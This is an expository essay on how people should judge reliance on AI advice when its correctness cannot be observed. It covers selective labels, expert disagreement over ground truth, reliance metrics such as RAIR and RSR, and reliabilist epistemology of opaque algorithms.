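# Appropriate reliance on AI when its correctness can never be observed

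## What appropriate reliance means, and when correctness cannot be observed

Appropriate reliance, a concept from research on automation and human-computer interaction, concerns when a person should act on a machine's output and when to set it aside. Engineers and psychologists first studied this question for autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers. It now arises for AI systems that advise doctors, judges and lenders, and for anyone who asks a chatbot a question. Most definitions compare what the user did with what turned out to be true, but for a good deal of advice, nobody will ever learn whether it was right. When correctness is unobservable in this way, it is much less clear what a sensible user should do.

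A doctor asks an AI system whether treatment A or treatment B is better for one patient. The system recommends A, the doctor prescribes it, and the patient recovers. The recovery does not show that the recommendation was right, because the patient might have recovered on B too, and faster. If the patient had stayed ill, that would not have shown the recommendation was wrong, because B might have done no better. The doctor wants to compare how this patient fares on A with how the same patient fares on B, but can only ever observe one of the two. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A trial that gives A to some patients and B to others can show which treatment does better on average, but not which was better for this patient.

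### Reliance, trust and deference

Reliance means acting on an AI system's output or believing it. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal in a situation where the person is uncertain and vulnerable. Trust usually guides reliance, but a person can have one without the other. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on, and a clerk may distrust a system but have to use it anyway. Deference is a strong form of reliance, in which a person adopts the system's answer in place of their own, wholly or in large part. A doctor who leaned towards treatment B but prescribes A because the system recommended it has deferred, unlike a doctor who had already settled on A.

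People rely on automation both too much and too little. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. They report a more precise definition, in which over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance is doing neither. To use the formal measures built on this definition, researchers need to know which advice was correct.

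By that standard, the doctor relied well if A really was better for the patient and over-relied if B was better. There may well be a fact about which happened, but nobody can check it. Lee and See's older standard is less demanding because it compares a person's trust with the system's general capability. Someone could in principle know that capability without knowing how any particular piece of advice turned out.

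Their term for this match is calibration, which also has a second meaning. A person's trust is calibrated when it fits how trustworthy the system is. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, gives the standard example of a system that is correct on about 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence. Neither kind of calibration guarantees the other. If a doctor treats a well-calibrated system's 70% confidence as certainty, the doctor's trust is poorly calibrated. A doctor's trust can also be calibrated when the system is not, if the doctor has learned that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 60% of the time and discounts them accordingly.

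### Outcomes that come late, or never

Both kinds of calibration depend on ground truth, the correct answer against which someone could check an output. Ground truth can be missing for at least four reasons: the outcome may come too late to matter, the decision itself may hide the outcome, experts may disagree about the right answer, or the fact may be accessible only through the advisor. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a framework for comparing AI systems with the processes they replace, uses slightly different categories: unknowable, delayed, expensive and withheld. The last two are easier to resolve, since money or openness would be enough, but a user who has neither the money nor the access still cannot check the output.

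Delay is the mildest of the four. Chen and colleagues give the example of an organisation that approves a vendor and discovers fraud years later. The outcome can still be used to judge whoever gave the advice, but it comes too late to help the person who had to decide, and by then the organisation may be using a different system.

The problem is worse when a decision prevents anyone from checking whether it was right. A judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether the defendant would have come to court if released. A university never sees the grades that the applicants it rejected would have earned. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this pattern in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Past decisions determine which cases receive a label, meaning a recorded outcome. The labelled cases are not a random sample, because judges release the people they think are safe.

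D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting the problem as a consultant on small loans. When the AI system would have refused a loan that the human loan officers approved, its decision was easy to check because repayment records showed whether the borrower defaulted. When it would have approved a loan that the officers refused, there were no repayment records to check. This is a serious gap for a lender that hopes to use AI to extend credit to more people.

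One response is to fill in the missing labels. In *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, Steging and Zbiegień (2026) tried this on 90,732 court cases from Pennsylvania. Because defendants who were denied bail were in custody, only 0.01% of them failed to appear. The researchers trained models to predict failure to appear under five rules for handling these defendants: assume that all of them would have come to court if released, assume that none would, drop their cases, drop their cases and reweight the rest to compensate, or borrow labels from similar defendants who had gone free. The choice of rule changed the predictions more than the choice of model did. Every rule rests on an assumption that cannot be tested with the data, so any accuracy figure for such a system depends partly on which assumption its developers made.

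The doctor's case is worse in one respect, because prescribing either A or B doesn't show whether A was better than B. The judge only needs to know whether a defendant would appear if free, and can find out by releasing them.

### Expert opinion as ground truth

Where no outcome is available, developers usually ask experts for the right answer, but experts disagree more than an outsider might expect. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which physicians, typically two per case, judged whether AI answers to health questions met written criteria. The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. Differences between individual physicians, such as how strictly they graded, accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the grades. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, which leaves over four-fifths tied to the particular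 case. Some of the disagreement looks avoidable, since missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of a split, but this part explains only about 3% of the variation. Genuine medical ambiguity had no measurable effect on the odds.

Datasets tend to hide disagreement among experts because they need one label per case. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) points out that a majority vote gives a two-to-one split the same label as a unanimous verdict. Gitau applies this to bone marrow smears, in which specialists count plasma cells to diagnose a blood cancer. Experienced specialists disagree about which borderline cells count as plasma cells. A model that scores 94% against their labels agrees with a professional consensus 94% of the time, but that doesn't mean it is right about the patient 94% of the time. The score can be too high or too low,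 since a model loses marks when it is right and the panel is wrong.

The best-known field evidence on this comes from a major US hospital, where Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really 'True'?*, followed managers as they evaluated five AI tools. They observed for 11 months and conducted more than 40 long interviews. All five tools had scored high on standard accuracy measures, based on labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations in the hospital's own pilots. In a later account for managers, *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023) add that several did extremely poorly.

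One of the tools classified mammograms as likely cancer or likely benign. It had made headlines by beating every radiologist who took part in a test. The managers found that the developers had taken the correct answers from a panel of radiologists, who judged each case from a single mammogram, the same image the tool received. The tool had therefore matched the panel's labels better than the individual radiologists did. No radiologist at the hospital would have settled a case from one mammogram. The accepted standard was a biopsy result and the patient's long-term health. Where a biopsy was unavailable or unwise, doctors compared images over several visits, examined the patient, weighed family history and sometimes ordered more scans. The managers decided to work with the hospital's own data scientists on a new tool with better labels.

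Lebovitz and colleagues describe this as the difference between know-what, the verdict an expert writes down, and know-how, the practices experts use to handle their uncertainty about that verdict. The labels captured only the know-what. The study compares five tools in one organisation against managers' expectations, so it does not give a general failure rate for such tools. It does show how expert opinion comes to be treated as fact when a tool's accuracy is scored. In the mammogram case, better ground truth existed but was expensive to obtain. For outlining brain tumours, another task at the same hospital, experts had not agreed on any single method for judging who was right.

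### Facts that only the advisor can reach

When experts disagree, people can at least compare human opinions. Suppose instead that an AI system reports a pattern across ten million documents, and only closely related systems can process the archive. A person can read a few hundred documents and find nothing that contradicts the report, but the claim is about the whole archive, and checking all of it would require the same system or one that probably shares its faults. More capable systems will presumably produce more advice of this kind. Difficulty alone does not make a claim impossible to check. A separate program can verify every step of a computer-checked proof, even if the user cannot follow a single line.

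### One answer, and the system's accuracy

We can estimate how accurate a system is even when no one will ever know whether a particular answer is right. Suppose a laboratory picks 1,000 of a system's readings at random, runs a definitive test on each, and finds 900 correct. The next reading isn't tested, so no one will ever learn whether it was right, but its user still has good grounds for thinking that readings like it are right about nine times in ten.

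The choice between treatments is harder, because no definitive test is available at any price. Suppose a large trial finds that 70% of patients recover on A and 50% on B. Perhaps 20 patients in every 100 recover only on A, and none recover only on B. The same results could also occur if 50 recover only on A and 30 only on B. A system that always recommends A therefore gives the right advice to between 20% and 50% of patients, and the trial cannot narrow that range. The trial does establish that following the advice produces 20 more recoveries per 100 patients than doing the opposite. For many purposes, that difference is the measure of accuracy a doctor cares about, though it is not the share of patients for whom the advice was correct.

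Researchers can also test advice that differs from patient to patient. Maas, Kent and colleagues (2023), in *Performance metrics for models designed to predict treatment effect*, pair each untreated patient in a trial with the most similar treated one. A pair scores 1 if only the treated patient did well, −1 if only the untreated one did, and 0 if both fared the same. The average score over many pairs shows whether the benefits a model predicted match the benefits that groups of patients received. A single pair is weak evidence of how much either patient benefited, because it compares two different people.

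*Individualised treatment effects of corticosteroids in IgA nephropathy* (Hölscher, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of such evidence. The study used records of 1,022 patients with this kidney disease to build and test a model that predicts who benefits from steroids. Across all the patients, steroids brought no significant improvement over five years. In the validation group, patients predicted to benefit went 0.43 years longer without serious decline if they took steroids, while steroids did not help the others. The patients had not received steroids at random, so doctors' reasons for prescribing them may explain part of the difference, and the researchers call for trials. Even after a perfect trial, a patient predicted to benefit could not tell whether steroids had helped them.

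The same approach sometimes works for selective labels. Suppose a court gives judges an AI risk score in a random half of cases. The two halves are alike, so about the same number of defendants in each, N, would miss court if released. If judges with the score release 8 of these defendants and judges without it release 10, they detain N − 8 and N − 10 respectively. The difference is 2 whatever N is, so the court can compare the two groups' errors without learning how the detained would have behaved. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used a trial of this design and found that risk scores did not make a judge's cash bail decisions more accurate.

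The method weakens once the AI system decides alone. D'Amour explains that no one then observes what happens to people the system would have released but the judges did not, so the data give only upper and lower limits on how the system compares with the judges. Those limits are further apart the more often the system would have released people the judges did not. A trial cannot test the pattern in the ten million documents, because neither half of the trial would contain an outcome to count.

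## The outcome-based view: relying on AI when it is right

Most experiments on reliance avoid hidden outcomes by using tasks with an answer key. Participants might solve logic puzzles or decide whether hotel reviews are fake, and researchers mark every answer. On the outcome-based view, someone relied well if they followed the advice when it was correct and rejected it when it was not. This view is simple and captures what people want from an advisor.

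### How researchers measure appropriate reliance

Lee and See's standard, that trust should match capability, includes resolution and functional specificity as well as calibration. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. Someone who trusts a system that is right 95% of the time only slightly more than one that is right 60% of the time has low resolution. Functional specificity is how well trust distinguishes between the different things a system does. For example, a doctor might trust a system to catch drug interactions but not to choose between treatments. None of the three requires knowing whether any single answer is correct.

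Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, work case by case instead. A person decides alone, sees the AI's advice, and then decides again. The researchers leave out every case in which the first decision and the advice agree, because nobody can tell whether the person then relied on the AI or on their own judgement. Two ratios describe the remaining cases:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to correct advice ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was correct

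Relative self-reliance (RSR) = refusals of incorrect advice ÷ all cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was incorrect

Suppose a doctor classifies scans as benign or malignant and disagrees with an AI system on 50 of them. The system is right about 30 of these, and the doctor switches to its answer on 18, so RAIR is 18/30, or 0.6. The doctor is right about the other 20 and keeps the original answer on 15, so RSR is 15/20, or 0.75. A doctor who scored 1 on both would end up with the right answer on all 50 scans.

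Raees and Papangelis credit Schemmer and colleagues with defining appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. The two ratios measure that ability, but the 2023 paper defines reliance as appropriate only if the person and the AI perform better together than either does alone. In the paper's experiment, about 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI's verdict raised RAIR from 30% to 39% and left RSR at around 70%. Participants were still not significantly more accurate with the AI than without it, so by the paper's definition they did not rely on it appropriately.

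A simpler method applies the definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance directly, sorting decisions into four groups by whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it. This method doesn't need a first decision, but it can attribute mistakes to the AI that people would have made anyway. If a person and the AI both start with the same wrong answer and the person keeps it, this method counts that as over-reliance, while Schemmer and colleagues exclude the case.

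Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, ten take the simpler approach and ten take Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The other two measure whether the AI's influence on a person's decision was helpful or harmful. Sixteen experiments report the accuracy of final decisions, 13 report over-reliance, ten report RAIR and nine report RSR. Calculating any of these figures requires an answer key. The reviewers excluded experiments that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so their counts show how common each measure of appropriate reliance is but not how much of all reliance research depends on answer keys. They also point out that researchers have mostly used these measures for classification tasks with a fixed right answer, which the output of generative AI often lacks.

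### What each definition needs

Some definitions combine several standards. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) define appropriate reliance as relying on a system where it is accurate, "or more precisely, where it is more accurate than humans". They add that users should not rely on it where it is inaccurate or, ideally, whenever it is wrong. Researchers who have an answer key can measure reliance against all of these standards, but when they have none, it matters a great deal which one they mean.

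Each definition needs one of three quantities: the truth of each answer, the system's overall accuracy, or the probability that an answer is right given what the user can see. The table shows how the four kinds of hidden correctness affect each quantity.

| | Truth of each answer | Overall accuracy | Probability that this answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Definitions that need it** | RAIR, RSR, four-way sorting | Trust that matches capability | Following whichever party is likelier to be right |
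| **The outcome comes late** | Exists, but arrives too late to help | Past cases give a figure, perhaps for an older system | Similar past cases give an estimate |
| **The decision hides the outcome** | Probably exists, but nobody can observe it | Trials give comparisons or a range, not always a figure | An estimate needs a trial or an untestable assumption |
| **Experts disagree** | May not exist | Only the rate of agreement with experts is available | Only the chance that an expert would agree is available |
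| **Only the advisor can reach the fact** | Exists, but only the advisor can reach it | Available only for questions that people can check | Depends on whether that record carries over |

When experts disagree, there may be no truth to find. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose between AI advisors, notes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. If so, the outcome-based standard can't be used to judge whether someone was right to follow it. In the other three rows, reliance may well be right or wrong by this standard, but nobody can find out which, or at least not in time.

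### In defence of a standard nobody can apply

A defender of the outcome-based view can accept everything in the table, because what makes a decision right is a separate question from how people can tell. A winning scratch card is a winning card even if nobody ever scratches it. Likewise, if treatment A really was better for a patient, the doctor who followed the advice to prescribe it followed correct advice, even if nobody ever finds out.

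The defender can add that the other standards derive their appeal from this one. A doctor prefers a system that is right 90% of the time to one that is right 60% of the time because she wants to be right about more patients. People would have little reason to care about accuracy if it had no connection to getting particular answers right.

An unreachable ideal can also serve as an upper bound for judging real performance. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which teams of experienced players could mute an AI teammate to stop it from answering. The researchers compared the teams with the best possible muting strategy for someone who knew every question and every AI response in advance. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, and those eight captured 79% of the maximum gain.

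This is a good defence of the claim that unobservable advice can be correct or incorrect. It is less useful as a standard for guiding users or grading them. Gor and colleagues needed to know which answers were right to calculate the 79%. A doctor who is told to follow the advice only when it is correct can't use that instruction without some way to tell when it is.

People can sometimes tell whether an AI system is right, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. If the system draws a path through a maze, a person can trace the path and see whether it works. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that AI explanations improve decisions only when they let people check the answer in this way. It lists 29 experimental tasks in which people received explanations. In five, the explanations allowed people to verify the answer, and in all five, people with the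 AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, where people did just as well with only the AI's recommendation and confidence score. So people can follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice in some tasks, but correctness is observable in those tasks.

Grading reliance by outcomes is difficult even when the outcomes are known. Fok and Weld ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment happened to go badly. They also describe two loan applications with identical details, for which an AI system makes the same prediction. If one borrower repays and the other defaults, then on the outcome-based view relying on the AI was appropriate for one loan and inappropriate for the other, although the lender had no way to distinguish them. A defender of the view can reply that this kind of luck evens out over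 many loans. That works only if the lender eventually sees who repaid, because outcomes that stay hidden can't be averaged.

Perfect reliance by the outcome-based standard also doesn't guarantee good decisions. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI system is right about only 10% of images, but its explanations let people recognise when it is right. Avery and Blake both accept its correct answers and solve the rest themselves. Alone, Avery is 80% accurate and Blake is 50%. With the AI, Avery gets 10% + (90% × 80%) = 82% right and Blake gets 10% + (90% × 50%) = 55%. Their reliance is equally good by that standard, even though Blake is wrong far more often.

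### Grading the strategy instead

Fok and Weld call the standard definition outcome-graded reliance and propose replacing it with strategy-graded reliance, in which a person should accept the AI's recommendation when they can expect the AI to do better than they would, and reject it otherwise. Suppose a person has been right 60% of the time and an AI system 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure and follows the system, which then makes one of its rare errors. The decision to follow it was inappropriate under the outcome-graded definition but appropriate under the strategy-graded one, and the strategy-graded judgment seems correct.

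A lot depends on what information the expectation uses. The simplest option is each party's past performance, but a person who used only that would follow the same party every time, so the two together could never outperform the better one. Schemmer and colleagues accept that policy when errors are random, because then no one can identify the bad advice. If the errors follow a pattern, a person can do better by looking at the case. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works but can go wrong in snow, so experienced photographers override it there. The recommendation itself can also be informative. If an AI system rarely raises false alarms but often misses problems, a user might accept its positive findings and check the negative ones.

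All of these strategies rely on past cases whose outcomes someone saw. The photographer knows about snow because some earlier pictures came out badly. Strategy grading therefore still requires labels on similar cases, even though it doesn't require one on the present case.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) put a similar idea into mathematical form in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They begin with a contradiction in how researchers diagnose poor reliance. If people with an AI system do worse than the system alone, they would have scored higher by always following it, which suggests they under-relied. But when researchers grade each decision, they often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which they call over-reliance. Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it.

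They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own:

Reliance level = Pr(final decision = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's first answer)

They compare this with the reliance level of an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the same case and the same two answers, knows how likely each is to be right in such a case, and always picks the one with the higher expected payoff. A real person can fall short by following the AI too often or too rarely, which is called reliance loss, or by following it in the wrong cases, which is called discrimination loss.

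For example, suppose a doctor and a system disagree on 100 scans, and on each scan exactly one of them is right. The system is right on 48 of the 60 sharp scans but only 12 of the 40 blurred ones. The rational decision-maker follows it on the sharp scans and overrides it on the blurred ones, which gives 48 + 28 = 76 correct answers. A doctor who follows the system on 60 scans chosen at random gets 52 right on average. This doctor relies on the system as often as the rational decision-maker does, so the whole shortfall of 24 is discrimination loss. Always following the system gives 60 correct answers, so in this case a doctor who over-relies does better than one who follows the system the right number of times but picks the scans at random.

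Guo and colleagues found the same problem in real data when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI system's help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected over-reliance. Participants did follow the system more often than the rational decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

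### What survives without an answer key

An observer can calculate the reliance level without labels. The same is true of two of the simpler measures in Raees and Papangelis's review: how often people agree with the AI, and how often they switch to its answer. In the earlier example of 50 disagreements, the doctor switched on 18 scans where the system was right and on 5 where it was wrong. Without knowing the correct answers, an observer would still count 23 switches, a reliance level of 46%.

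This does not show whether the doctor chose well. RAIR and RSR are both 1 if the system was right on exactly the 23 scans where the doctor switched, and both 0 if it was right on exactly the other 27.

Knowing the system's accuracy on disagreements helps a doctor who cannot tell good advice from bad, but it is little help in judging the choices the doctor actually made. Suppose biopsies on similar scans suggest that the system is right on about 30 of the 50. The doctor would then expect about 30 correct answers from always following it and 20 from never following it. But the doctor's 23 switches could include anywhere from 3 to 23 correct ones, so the doctor could have ended up right on as few as 3 of the 50 scans or as many as 43.

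The rational benchmark can still apply in one important case where no one can tell which answers were correct. Guo and colleagues score decisions by their payoffs, and a randomised trial like the earlier one can estimate average payoffs. More patients in that trial recovered on A than on B, so a doctor with no other relevant information has good reason to follow a recommendation of A. The doctor can decide by expected value without knowing which treatment is correct for the individual patient.

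Without a trial or a checked sample, the benchmark needs probabilities from another source, such as methods that estimate calibration from a system's outputs alone. Users could also supply their own probabilities, and an observer could then check whether they followed the AI whenever they thought it was more likely to be right. This would test whether their choices fit their beliefs, but not whether those beliefs were accurate.

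### More correct decisions without better judgement

Even when the correct answers are known, a higher score for appropriate reliance can be misleading. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. Each person judged 16 cars with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only the system's overall verdict. Others also saw written explanations, separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and its specifications, or both.

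The researchers measured appropriate reliance as the share of final decisions that were correct. It was 61.8% among people who saw only the overall verdict and 66.9% among those who saw everything. The second group followed correct advice more often (77.4% compared with 67.8%), but also incorrect advice (64.6% compared with 56.2%).

Most of the 5.1-point improvement came from following the AI more often. The AI was right on 75% of the cars and there were only two possible answers, so someone who followed it at random on a share *f* of the cars would be right on 0.75*f* + 0.25(1 − *f*) of them. Overall, the first group followed the AI 64.9% of the time and the second group 74.1%. Following it at random at those rates would have given scores of about 57.5% and 62.1%, a difference of 4.6 points. Both groups did somewhat better than chance at choosing when to follow the AI, but the extra information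 barely improved their choices. Participants would have scored higher, at 75%, if they had followed it every time.

Each participant saw only four pieces of wrong advice, so the study could have missed a small improvement in people's ability to spot errors. But when the AI's two separate verdicts agreed, showing them cut the rate at which people overrode incorrect advice from 37.5% to 25.0%, and raised the rate at which they followed correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0%. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them made almost no difference. Participants seem to have taken agreement as a sign that the AI was correct, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that it was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed.

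Participants never learned whether they were right, and the answer key came from three car experts. Mishra and colleagues needed those experts' answers to see that the extra information helped. If the AI had been right only 40% of the time, the same increase in following it would have lowered the score by almost two points. Without the answer key, the two cases would have looked the same, because in both people would have followed the AI about nine percentage points more often.

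## The reliabilist view: trusting an output because the process is reliable

Reliabilism, a family of theories about knowledge and justified belief, holds that whether a belief is justified depends on the reliability of the process that produced it. It therefore treats Fok and Weld's two identical loan applications alike, even though only one borrower repaid. If the system usually gets such cases right, the lender was justified in believing both predictions, including the false one.

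The philosopher Alvin Goldman set out the most common version of reliabilism, process reliabilism, in the 1970s. A reliable process is one that tends to produce true beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* describes the simplest form of the theory, in which a person knows something if they believe it, it is true, and a reliable process formed the belief. A justified belief needs the reliable process but doesn't have to be true. Someone who sees rain through the window is justified in believing that it is raining, but someone who guesses is not, even if the guess is right.

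Reliabilism is promising when correctness is unobservable, because nobody has to check the particular output. In the earlier laboratory example, 900 of 1,000 tested readings were correct, so a reliabilist can say that believing the next, untested reading is justified. Goldman's version requires only that the process be reliable. Whether the believer must also have reason to think it is reliable is a separate dispute.

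### Opacity and evidence from outside the system

Computational reliabilism applies this theory to computers. Durán and Formanek developed it for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2018), in response to what the philosopher Paul Humphreys called epistemic opacity. A process is opaque to someone who doesn't know all the steps that matter for justifying its result. Durán and Formanek distinguish between having no access to the steps, because the computer produces and discards them too quickly, and having a record of every step that would take too long to check. A programmer who knows the hardware well can justify every step of a program that prints "hello world". Human limits make this impossible for most scientific computing, and Humphreys calls such processes essentially opaque.

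If people had to survey the steps before they could justifiably believe a result, they could believe very little of what computers produce. Durán and Formanek conclude that the justification has to come from outside the computation. Their principle is roughly:

If a person's belief in *p* results from *m*, and *m* is a reliable computational process, then the belief in *p* is justified.

Here *p* is any claim about the computer's results. Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a process is reliable: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge.

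Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medicine. They imagine a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff can't follow its calculations, but they are justified in trusting a dose because the system gives trustworthy results most of the time. Duran (2023), in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, asks what makes machine learning in general reliable, and Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, gives the fullest statement of the theory.

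The main alternative is transparency, which means justifying an output by showing how the algorithm computed it. Durán and Jongsma object that the explanation then needs justifying too. Suppose an opaque system classifies moles, and a second program lists size, shape and colour as the features the system used. The user now has to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque and may have missed a variable that mattered. Durán adds that it is circular to justify an output by pointing to the functions that computed it.

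The first objection is awkward for a reliabilist to make, because if opaque processes can justify beliefs by being reliable, then a reliable explanation program can justify beliefs about how the classifier works, even if the program is opaque. The second objection is stronger, because even a perfect account of how the classifier works doesn't show that moles of a certain size, shape and colour are malignant. Showing that takes medical knowledge from elsewhere. Neither objection applies to explanations that let people check the answer itself, such as the path through a maze.

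Transparency still has a role in computational reliabilism. Durán and Jongsma call it necessary but not sufficient for establishing that an algorithm is reliable. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, makes the same point as a criticism, arguing that features inside a system are indispensable to its reliability.

### Reliability as a propensity

By Durán's 2026 definition, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. A reliable system produces outputs that are true, scientifically valid or accurate representations most of the time. To achieve this, people must have designed, coded and maintained it according to a range of reliability indicators, which are methods, metrics, forms of expertise and community practices that give reason to call an algorithm reliable.

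The "only if" in the definition is too strong. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI system that is right about only 10% of images, but whose explanations let people recognise its correct answers. Someone who recognises a correct answer this way is justified in believing it, even though the system is unreliable. The definition better describes when people can believe an output just because the system produced it.

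Durán also uses "true" loosely, to mean adequate for the purpose. This makes reliability easier to establish when correctness can't be observed, because experts can agree that a result is good enough for their purposes without knowing whether it is exactly right. But it doesn't help the doctor much, because the doctor's purpose is to find out whether A or B is better for the patient.

Durán describes reliability as a propensity to produce true outputs across an appropriate range of cases. An AI system may have this propensity before anyone has used it, just as a weighted die is already likely to land on six before anyone rolls it. An excellent track record doesn't guarantee reliability, because the system may have been lucky, like a fair die that lands on six four times in a row.

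Durán says that the choice between frequency and propensity makes no difference to his argument. The choice matters more when outcomes are hidden. If reliability were just a recorded success rate, a system whose successes nobody could record would have no reliability. If reliability is a propensity, people can have other evidence for it, just as they can find out that a die is loaded by weighing it. The question is whether reliability indicators provide such evidence.

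### Which indicators need ground truth

Durán divides the indicators into three types. The first, technical performance, includes accuracy, error rates, data handling and software design. One of his examples is a system that predicts how a patient's disease will progress. Developers can validate it by comparing its predictions with the records of earlier patients who had the same form of the disease.

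Durán and Jongsma define verification as comparison with known solutions and validation as comparison with experimental data, so both indicators of reliability need ground truth. For a choice between treatments A and B, trials can supply experimental data on the average benefit, but not on the benefit to an individual patient.

Some technical indicators of reliability can be checked without knowing the correct answers. Durán discusses the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software faults led to radiation overdoses. Its error messages were cryptic, its operators weren't trained to understand them, and it had no backup safety mechanism. An inspector could have found all this without knowing the right dose for any patient. But such checks are better at exposing unreliable systems than at identifying reliable ones, because a program with clear error messages can still calculate the wrong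 dose. Robustness analysis has a similar weakness. It can show that a result doesn't depend on one questionable assumption in a model, but the result can still be wrong.

Durán's second type, computer-based scientific practice, concerns how well a system incorporates established theories, concepts and expertise. His main example is BenevolentAI, which researchers used during the COVID-19 pandemic to look for existing drugs that might help patients. It identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Its knowledge graph, a map of relationships between diseases, genes and drugs, showed that baricitinib blocks a protein linked to the virus's entry into cells. Durán compares this system with an imaginary one that suggests a drug by analysing data without any of this biology. Researchers have more reason to believe the real system, even before any patient takes the drug.

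Theory can support an output without ground truth for the question at hand. But the theory became credible through earlier experiments whose results people could see, so its support still depends indirectly on ground truth. That support can also be weak. For example, drugs with a plausible mechanism often fail in trials. Some questions, such as how a judge should decide a contested case, have no comparable theory.

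Expertise belongs to this second type too, and it may not transfer between places. Durán gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. He describes it as a success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local clinicians' best diagnosis. He concludes that a system may be reliable only locally, though the comparison measures agreement with clinicians rather than accuracy.

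The third type is the social construction of reliability, meaning the debates, replications and other processes through which communities come to accept or reject a system's outputs. After BenevolentAI identified baricitinib, other researchers warned that the drug could impair antiviral defences and harm patients with weak immune systems. Those who had proposed the drug largely accepted this, and further laboratory tests supported their original case. The debate helped establish which patients the recommendation was good for.

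Another of Durán's examples shows how a community can notice a problem that accuracy figures don't show. A neural network for predicting the risks of pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically accurate, but these patients had received different care from the others, and doctors expect such a model to compare patients who receive the same care. Nobody could observe how the patients with asthma would have fared with ordinary care, but doctors who knew how hospitals treat asthma could still see the problem.

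Community indicators don't require knowing the correct answer, but they are more informative when people have independent evidence to argue about. Baricitinib's critics could appeal to known biology, and its supporters could run laboratory tests. Experts debating the pattern in ten million documents would have very little such evidence. If they all accepted it, that might only be because they had consulted similar AI systems.

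Durán says that technical performance is necessary for reliability, and that neither of the first two types of indicator is sufficient. If technical performance had to include measured accuracy, no system could qualify as reliable where accuracy can't be measured, even if its theory were good and many experts accepted it. But Durán also says that no indicator is all-or-nothing, so good software practice might meet the technical requirement. People could then call a system reliable without ever having compared its answers with the truth.

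### The criminal-face classifier

Durán's best example of why accuracy isn't enough is a neural network Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to identify criminals from their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of people with no convictions and the rest of people who had convictions or were wanted by police. The network achieved an AUC of 0.954.

Durán takes the classifier's AUC to mean that it classified about 95% of faces correctly. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is instead the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen photo from the criminal group a higher score than a randomly chosen photo from the other group. Random scoring gives 0.5. The share of photos classified correctly also depends on the cutoff above which the classifier labels someone a criminal. Suppose every criminal scores above 0.8 and everyone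 else scores between 0.6 and 0.7. The AUC is 1, but with a cutoff of 0.5 the classifier labels everyone a criminal, which is correct for only 39% of the photos.

Wu and Zhang also retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%. They took this as evidence that the original result didn't come from overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training data that don't generalise. The network seems to have found a real difference between the two sets of photos, but that difference may have had nothing to do with criminality. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, recalls a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. Vandenburgh (2023) argues that this is why a high proportion of correct outputs doesn't justify trust. On this view, users can know that an output is correct only if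 the algorithm uses the right features and would still work in different circumstances.

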